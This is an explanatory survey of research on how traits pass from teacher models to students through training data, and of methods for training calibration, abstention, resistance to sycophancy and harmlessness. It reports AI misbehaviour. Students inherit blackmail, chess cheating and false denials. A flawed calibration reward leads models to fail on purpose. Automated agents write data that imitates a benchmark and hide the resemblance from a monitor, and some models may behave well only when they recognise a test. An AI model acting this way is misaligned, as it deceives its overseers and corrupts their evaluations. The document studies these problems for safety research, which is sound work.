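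Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes an experiment with a misaligned teacher that gave malicious answers. A student trained on this teacher's numbers gave unethical and dangerous answers more often, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told the magazine that meaningful references might have survived the filter. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying the trait of the teacher that produced them.

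The shift in preference can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026), a model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of its answers before training and in 42% after training on numbers from a cat-loving copy of itself.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose that giving the teacher its trait changed them by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J(x)$ describe how the output for a prompt $x$ responds to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\,\delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

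$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\delta,$$

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

On any prompt, including a list of numbers, the step moves the student closer to the teacher or leaves it at the same distance. A student with a different base model has a different $J$, and its parameters have different functions, so it may match the teacher's numbers without acquiring the trait. Even with a shared base model, the overlap may be too small to change the student's behaviour.

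#### Where the signal is

Many experiments give the teacher its trait through a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You love cats", without changing the teacher's parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations. They calculated the vector by comparing the teacher's average activations with and without the trait in its prompt.

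Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers left the students with almost none of the trait. Training on unaltered numbers gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the change in that direction removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helped predict which traits students would inherit. For four of sixteen animals, adding the vector to the original model did not affect its preferences, and students did not learn to like those four.

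Other explanations concern the numbers themselves. Zur and colleagues proposed that a model links some words to unrelated numbers, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persisted without such linked numbers. They traced it to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Their explanation is compatible with the steering-vector account, which describes what the student learns from the data rather than where in the data the signal lies.

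Masking the divergence tokens, so that the student does not train on them, removes most or all of the effect. This is difficult in practice because finding the tokens requires comparing the teacher with versions that have other traits. Removing the signal from the model's activations looks no easier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) trained students to match only a few randomly chosen coordinates of the teacher's internal state, and the preference largely disappeared only when they matched a single coordinate.

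#### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, whose rank limits how many directions the change can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

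Nief and colleagues also found that this inheritance depended heavily on the prompt. One student learned from a teacher that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt but in only 12.9% under an empty system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim about adapters. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, however, full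 fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

The additional lists had to be new. At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that memorising each list becomes harder as the number of lists grows, so learning the teacher's overall tendency becomes the simpler solution. Blank and colleagues had argued that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer, which scales the update to each parameter separately, but Feng and colleagues got it to work without one by using 100,000 different lists.

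These results are compatible with the theory of copied errors, in which a limited student filters out only what it cannot easily express. A preference that pushes every output in one direction is a simple pattern, so restricting the student can make it learn the preference instead of the details of each list. Developers who train on large synthetic datasets cannot assume that full fine-tuning will prevent the student from learning such a preference.

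Subliminal learning is still unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none for the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing, so they did not test the finding about mismatched prompts.

#### What passes, and how to detect it

Students do inherit some complex traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did this for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although the student's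 training data contained neither names nor French.

The same researchers also passed on a skill that the student lacked. They created a small random neural network and trained a teacher to predict its outputs, then trained the student on the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on ordinary text from the teacher learned the format of the answers, but its predictions explained none of the variation. In every successful experiment, the student performed worse than its teacher.

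A student can inherit a different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared students' preferences across 30 related traits at a time and found that another trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. For example, a teacher's liking for emerald increased the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved 39% of the time, almost as often as students of a cat-loving one. But students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites.

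Amjith and colleagues also used students trained on numbers to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and art styles hardly changed. A developer who tests for one exact trait in one medium can therefore miss what the student has inherited.

It is sometimes possible to recover the trait from the data. Suppose a teacher with the hidden prompt $s^\star$ wrote the answers $y$ to the questions $x$. If the original model $p$ tries to predict those answers under some other prompt $s$, its average loss is

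$$\mathbb{E}\,[-\log p(y \mid x, s)] = H + \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^\star)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big),$$

where $H$ does not depend on $s$, and the last term, averaged over the questions, measures how differently the model answers under the two prompts. The loss is lowest when $s$ has the same effect as $s^\star$.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for a readable prompt with a low loss. Their method identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on data from which students had not picked up the trait, and small changes to the training could bring the trait out. Passing tests therefore doesn't prove that a student's data are clean. The method was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from steering instead of a prompt.

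### Traits that pass between model families

Choosing a student from a different model family does not fully prevent it from inheriting a teacher's traits, even if subliminal learning needs a shared base model. Draganov and colleagues reported in 2026 that a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions could pass on a trait, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, to a different model. This happened after a judge that knew the target trait had filtered the answers. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found faint clues in the data that people and language models could often spot, so the transfer may be ordinary learning from hints that the filter missed.

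Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines traits that Gemini models pass on, including doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained a Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 project. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's original data. The student trained on Gemini's answers blackmailed more often than its teacher did.

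The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. Prompts where an answer mentioned a date mattered most for the doubts about the year, and prompts where a model role-played mattered most for blackmail. Deleting either group had almost no effect, but keeping the prompts and replacing their answers with Olmo's removed the corresponding trait. The researchers argue that this is not subliminal learning, because the teacher and student started from different parameters.

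Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found a similar pattern with open models from different developers. Gemma 4 taught Nemotron 3 in one experiment, and Qwen3.5 taught a small Llama model in another. The Qwen teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts it was asked about on topics that China censors.

| | Blackmail (Nemotron) | False denials (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% |
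| After training, with related examples deleted | 26% | 35% |
| After training, with answers from another model on related prompts | 9% | 5% |

To reduce blackmail, the other model rewrote the answers to 844 existing role-playing prompts. To reduce false denials, Conmy added 660 new prompts about China with honest answers. Only 4 of the original 20,000 examples were about sensitive Chinese topics, which explains why deleting them had so little effect. After deletion, the student's behavior on such prompts depends on how it generalizes from the teacher's other answers, whereas replacement answers train the desired behavior directly.

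Replacement requires knowing which prompts matter, and the link between role-play and blackmail was not obvious in advance. The blackmail behavior did not transfer from Gemma to a Qwen base model, and the result for a small Llama model was unclear because it could not follow the scenario well enough.

Gemma's tendency to express distress when users repeatedly call it wrong was also hard to filter out. Conmy deleted every answer in which a judge found any negative emotion, but the Qwen student still showed more distress than one taught by Llama. Deleting about twice as many answers made almost no difference. Reducing the distress in Gemma first may be easier, since *Gemma Needs Therapy* describes preference tuning on only 280 pairs as a simple way to do it.

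### Inoculation prompting

If a developer knows about a flaw in the training data but cannot remove it, they can write a training prompt that asks for it. For example, if the data contain insecure code, the prompt might ask for insecure code. After training, the developer leaves out this instruction, hoping the student will write insecure code only when asked. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

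The method works by leaving the student less to learn. Suppose the student gives a flawed answer with probability $p$ and a sound one otherwise. Training on a flawed example then increases the log-odds of the flawed answer at a rate proportional to $1-p$. If the prompt raises $p$ from 5% to 90%, $1-p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

This fits the findings of *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), where the more strongly a prompt brought out the flaw before training, the less of it remained afterwards. A developer can therefore compare many prompts using little compute before choosing one for a training run.

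The student may still have learned the flaw. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), examined models trained on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in other ways. Inoculated models rarely showed this malice by default, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back. Prompts about writing code also had some effect, even one that told the model to write secure code. An inoculated student can therefore pass an ordinary safety test and still misbehave when a user's prompt resembles the one used in training.

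The method also depends on finding a prompt that works. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits at all, perhaps because the untrained model refused. A more theatrical instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. Prompts had little effect for traits that a model cannot yet show, and the paper proposes trained adapters instead.

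Subliminal traits are harder to inoculate against because the developer may not know which trait to name. The formula behind Hu and colleagues' search suggests a possible solution. If the student trains under the teacher's own hidden prompt, its predictions already match the teacher's, so on average it has nothing to learn from the data. A recovered prompt close to the original should therefore remove most of the pressure to adopt the trait. This follows from the mathematics but still needs to be tested experimentally.

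## Can honesty, calibration and harmlessness be taught by a model without them?

Overconfidence and sycophancy can pass unintentionally from a teacher model to its student. Developers would like to train the opposite traits, but the models that write their training data may lack them. How well such training works depends largely on whether the right answer can be determined independently of the teacher. With an answer key, developers can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which questions it should decline to answer, and whether it has agreed with a false claim to please a user. Harmlessness has no answer key, only written principles that someone has to interpret.

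### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

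$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term disappears when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. The remaining $p^2$ is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 100% gives 0.20.

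This training doesn't require anyone to know $p$. The answer key is used only to mark each answer right or wrong, and training gradually moves the model's stated confidence toward the level that earns the highest average reward. An overconfident model can therefore write all the answers and confidence statements from which it learns to be calibrated.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often had reason to be unsure. The table gives expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

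| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. It also improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks, where rewarding right answers alone had made it worse, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 percentage points. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

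A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has no calibration error, and its Brier score would be about 0.24. The model trained with the calibration reward scored 0.21, and the one trained only on right answers scored 0.37. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the right overall level of confidence, and only a little from learning which answers to doubt.

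Prompting alone improved calibration much less. When the researchers asked the model trained only on right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

#### Failing on purpose

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If a developer rewards only calibration, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. More generally, if the Brier penalty has a weight of $k$, a calibrated answer earns on average

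$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

At $k = 1$ this is $p^2$, which is never negative. At $k = 2$ it is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose, which earns zero.

Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on similar questions with missing paragraphs and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

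| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, Brier penalty with $k = 1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, Brier penalty with $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty did the most damage on hard questions, as the formula predicts. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but did little harm on another, so a developer who tested only on the second would have missed the problem. Under rewards with this flaw, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and could be mistaken for modesty.

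Researchers are still extending the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

A model that never admits ignorance can still provide training data for admitting it, because a developer can use the model's mistakes to find what it doesn't know. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a 2024 method, R-Tuning, that does this. The model answers a set of training questions, and a judge checks its answers. Each training example contains the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it did not. After training, the developer treats an unsure answer as an abstention.

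A model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and not on others, so there is no sharp boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that abstention training can leave a model too cautious or still too ready to answer.

Reinforcement learning can explicitly set the boundary between answering and abstaining. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) chose a confidence threshold $\tau$ and set the reward to $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward for answering is $p - \tau$, which is better than abstaining only when $p$ exceeds $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.85$, one mistake cancels the reward from almost six right answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains a separate policy for each level of risk.

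Results so far are mixed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Terven and colleagues compared several versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, and the differences between them reversed between training runs.

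This kind of training compares several responses to the same question. If the model never abstains, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount. The comparison stays the same, so the model can't learn from the higher penalty for mistakes.

Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained an add-on to judge its answers. They collected 8,000 of the model's answers, graded them against an answer key, and trained a copy of the model with a small adapter to predict which were right. The system showed an answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above a set threshold. The table averages results at two thresholds on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

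| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Original model judging its own answers, after calibration | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 |

The judge's average reward was −0.012 on a second dataset, for which the researchers did not readjust it. It did better than the original model's own judgments but worse than never answering.

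The answer key also marked some correct answers wrong because it accepted only certain wordings. In a review of 150 responses, 40 of the 62 that the key had marked wrong were right. The sample was not representative, so the overall error rate is unknown. A judge trained on such labels may learn to withhold correct answers, but correcting the reviewed labels barely changed the TriviaQA result.

### Resisting flattery

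An answer key also helps against sycophancy, as long as the user's opinion concerns something with a known answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed this early on with Google's Flan-PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. Nearly all of these models rejected claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when asked directly, but they tended to agree with such a claim when the user was a self-described mathematics professor who agreed with it.

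The researchers did not need a teacher that resisted flattery. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned them into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. A template then added an invented user, with a name, an age and a university, who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The right answer depended only on the claim:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{claim, user's opinion}) = P(\text{true} \mid \text{claim}).$$

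A model can learn this rule only if it can judge the claim for itself. If it can't, the right answer will look random to it, and training may teach it to agree or disagree at random. The researchers therefore showed each model the claims without the user's opinion and removed those it got wrong. The 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically when trained without this step, but with it the model rejected almost all the false sums, whatever the user thought.

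The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended up agreeing with every false sum. The researchers suspect it passed the filter by guessing, so the claims left in its training data included many it did not understand.

The training data contained no mathematics, so the result on sums shows some generalization. Models of all sizes also repeated a user's views less often on political and philosophical questions with no right answer, by 4.7% to 10.0%. But the sums came in nearly the same format as the training examples, in which a professor stated an opinion and the model chose between "agree" and "disagree". A model could learn to ignore opinions in that format and still abandon a right answer when a user objects to it later in a conversation, the behaviour that worsened with the Olmo 3 preference pairs.

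### Harmlessness from written principles

No dataset contains the correct response to every dangerous request. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the answer key with 16 short written principles and had a model apply them. The first stage worked as follows:

1. A model that people had trained to be helpful, but not harmless, received a request meant to bring out harmful behaviour. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
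2. The researchers asked the model to identify anything harmful in its answer. It replied that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. They asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it now advised the user against the idea.
4. They repeated the criticism and revision, for four rounds in all, each time with a principle drawn at random.
5. They trained a new model on the original requests paired with the revised answers. The criticisms and the harmful first answers were not part of this data, but helpful answers to ordinary requests were.

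The process covered 182,831 requests. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to a randomly chosen principle. These choices and human judgments of helpfulness provided the reward for reinforcement learning.

After the first stage, the student was less harmful than its helpful-only teacher but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for harm. After the second stage, crowdworkers rated it less harmful than that model as well. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, and the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. With too much training, the student became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

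#### Did the teacher only need a different prompt?

The teacher in this experiment gave harmful answers but could explain what was wrong with them when asked. Bai and colleagues had also tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless of two responses. The models were right well over 90% of the time on 221 older comparisons. On a harder set, the largest models approached the accuracy of models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

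Other results suggest that the written principles added little knowledge. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles made the revisions more varied but not less harmful. For large models, asking for a revision without first asking for a criticism worked about as well, and many of the criticisms were inaccurate or exaggerated.

So the teacher had learned a good deal about harm but did not apply it by default. Training made the student do without instruction what the teacher did with it, so developers do not have to add the instruction to every conversation. But a fair test of whether the student exceeded its teacher would give the teacher the same principles in its prompt. The method also does not address harms that the teacher fails to recognise, and the judging model's biases can pass into the student.

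For calibration, by contrast, prompting barely helped.

### Automated researchers and self-made data

More recent work has made this use of prompts systematic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 that searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A monitor rejected any method that copied from the agents or used a larger model to write data. In 74% of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, the model being corrected wrote at least some of its own training data.

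For example, in one of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, the model answers a question and receives a templated challenge to its answer. It then writes two replies, one with a system prompt that makes it hold its position and one with a system prompt that makes it give in. Preference tuning on these pairs teaches the model to hold its position without the special prompt.

For deception, the best methods from human researchers and from the agents used the same idea. The human researchers found facts that the model reliably recalls and recorded its answers under a brief instruction to be honest. They then replaced the instruction with pressure to lie and trained the model to give the same honest answers. They also included cases where the pressure was to tell the truth, so that the model would not simply learn to contradict people.

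The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed, using three to five benchmarks per problem. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for exploiting a flawed measure of success and 82% for deception, but only 40% for claims that a source does not support, 39% for concealing uncertainty and 26% for sycophancy. Perhaps a prompt can bring out honest behaviour more easily than knowledge of what is true. But the models and benchmarks differed between problems, so the ranking is only suggestive.

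The leading method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. In conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour, the selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The training lowered instruction-following scores on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The researchers' capability check allowed these drops because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

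Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 make training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. This is encouraging for using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also used the audit score to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the 65% is probably too high.

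### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Sometimes a weak teacher has the desired property, and a developer wants a stronger student to acquire it or even exceed the teacher. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Trust* with a 14-million-parameter teacher and a 410-million-parameter student, both very small models.

To measure fairness, they had a model predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then took the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. To test robustness, they used sentences in unfamiliar styles, such as imitations of Shakespeare, and sentences altered to fool a model. For privacy, they measured how much of the emails in its training data a model would reproduce when given the opening words.

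The table shows when the student did better than its teacher. Training for a property means adding a term to the training objective or changing the training procedure, for example by penalising unequal predictions.

| Who was trained for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar styles | Altered sentences | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
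| Teacher and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when the answer is "no", the student sometimes gains something. Training only the teacher for fairness made the student fairer too, but not fairer than the teacher. Training the teacher on altered sentences raised its accuracy on them from 71% to 78%, and the student also improved but did not keep up with the teacher.

Consistent gains over the teacher appeared only when the researchers trained the student for the property directly, so the teacher's labels cannot explain all of the improvement. The gain on altered sentences also disappeared when the teacher had 70 million parameters.

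Privacy did not transfer from teacher to student. Privacy training limits how much the teacher memorises from its own emails, but the student learns from different emails, and the teacher's labels cannot prevent it from memorising them. Larger models also generally memorise more. The privacy-trained teacher reproduced 14% of the test text and its student 44%. Training the student for privacy as well reduced the student's figure to 26%.

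### Telling a property from a passed test

Many tests of these properties have a cheap solution that a student could learn instead of the property itself.

| Property | Cheap way to pass | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | State the same average confidence every time | Confidence is no higher on right answers |
| Knowing when to abstain | Never answer | Few questions get an answer |
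| Resistance to flattery | Always disagree with the user | The model disagrees when the user is right |
| Harmlessness | Refuse anything that sounds sensitive | The model refuses harmless requests |
| Equal treatment | Predict the same thing for everyone | Predictions are inaccurate |

A second measurement rules out these simple solutions, but a student can also learn the format of a test. Chen and colleagues found that methods optimised on only one benchmark did not generalise. Their agents sometimes tried to exploit this, for example by writing training data that imitated a benchmark and hiding the resemblance from the monitor. A convincing evaluation therefore needs formats and situations that nobody used to develop the method, including long conversations and tasks with real consequences.

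Even then, a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. In experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the models more likely to notice they were being evaluated. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring the old behaviour back. Tests can also miss hidden traits that a model picked up from its training data.

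Honesty is harder to test because it depends on what a model believes, which a developer can't look up in an answer key. Chen and colleagues measure deception with benchmarks that take a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then check whether the model contradicts that answer under pressure. A model could pass by giving the same false answer both times. Training for consistency may even encourage this, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that such training can reinforce misaligned tendencies a model already has. Where the truth is known, a developer can catch a consistent falsehood by checking the neutral answer too. For questions that nobody can answer independently, the test couldn't distinguish a consistent lie from an honest belief.
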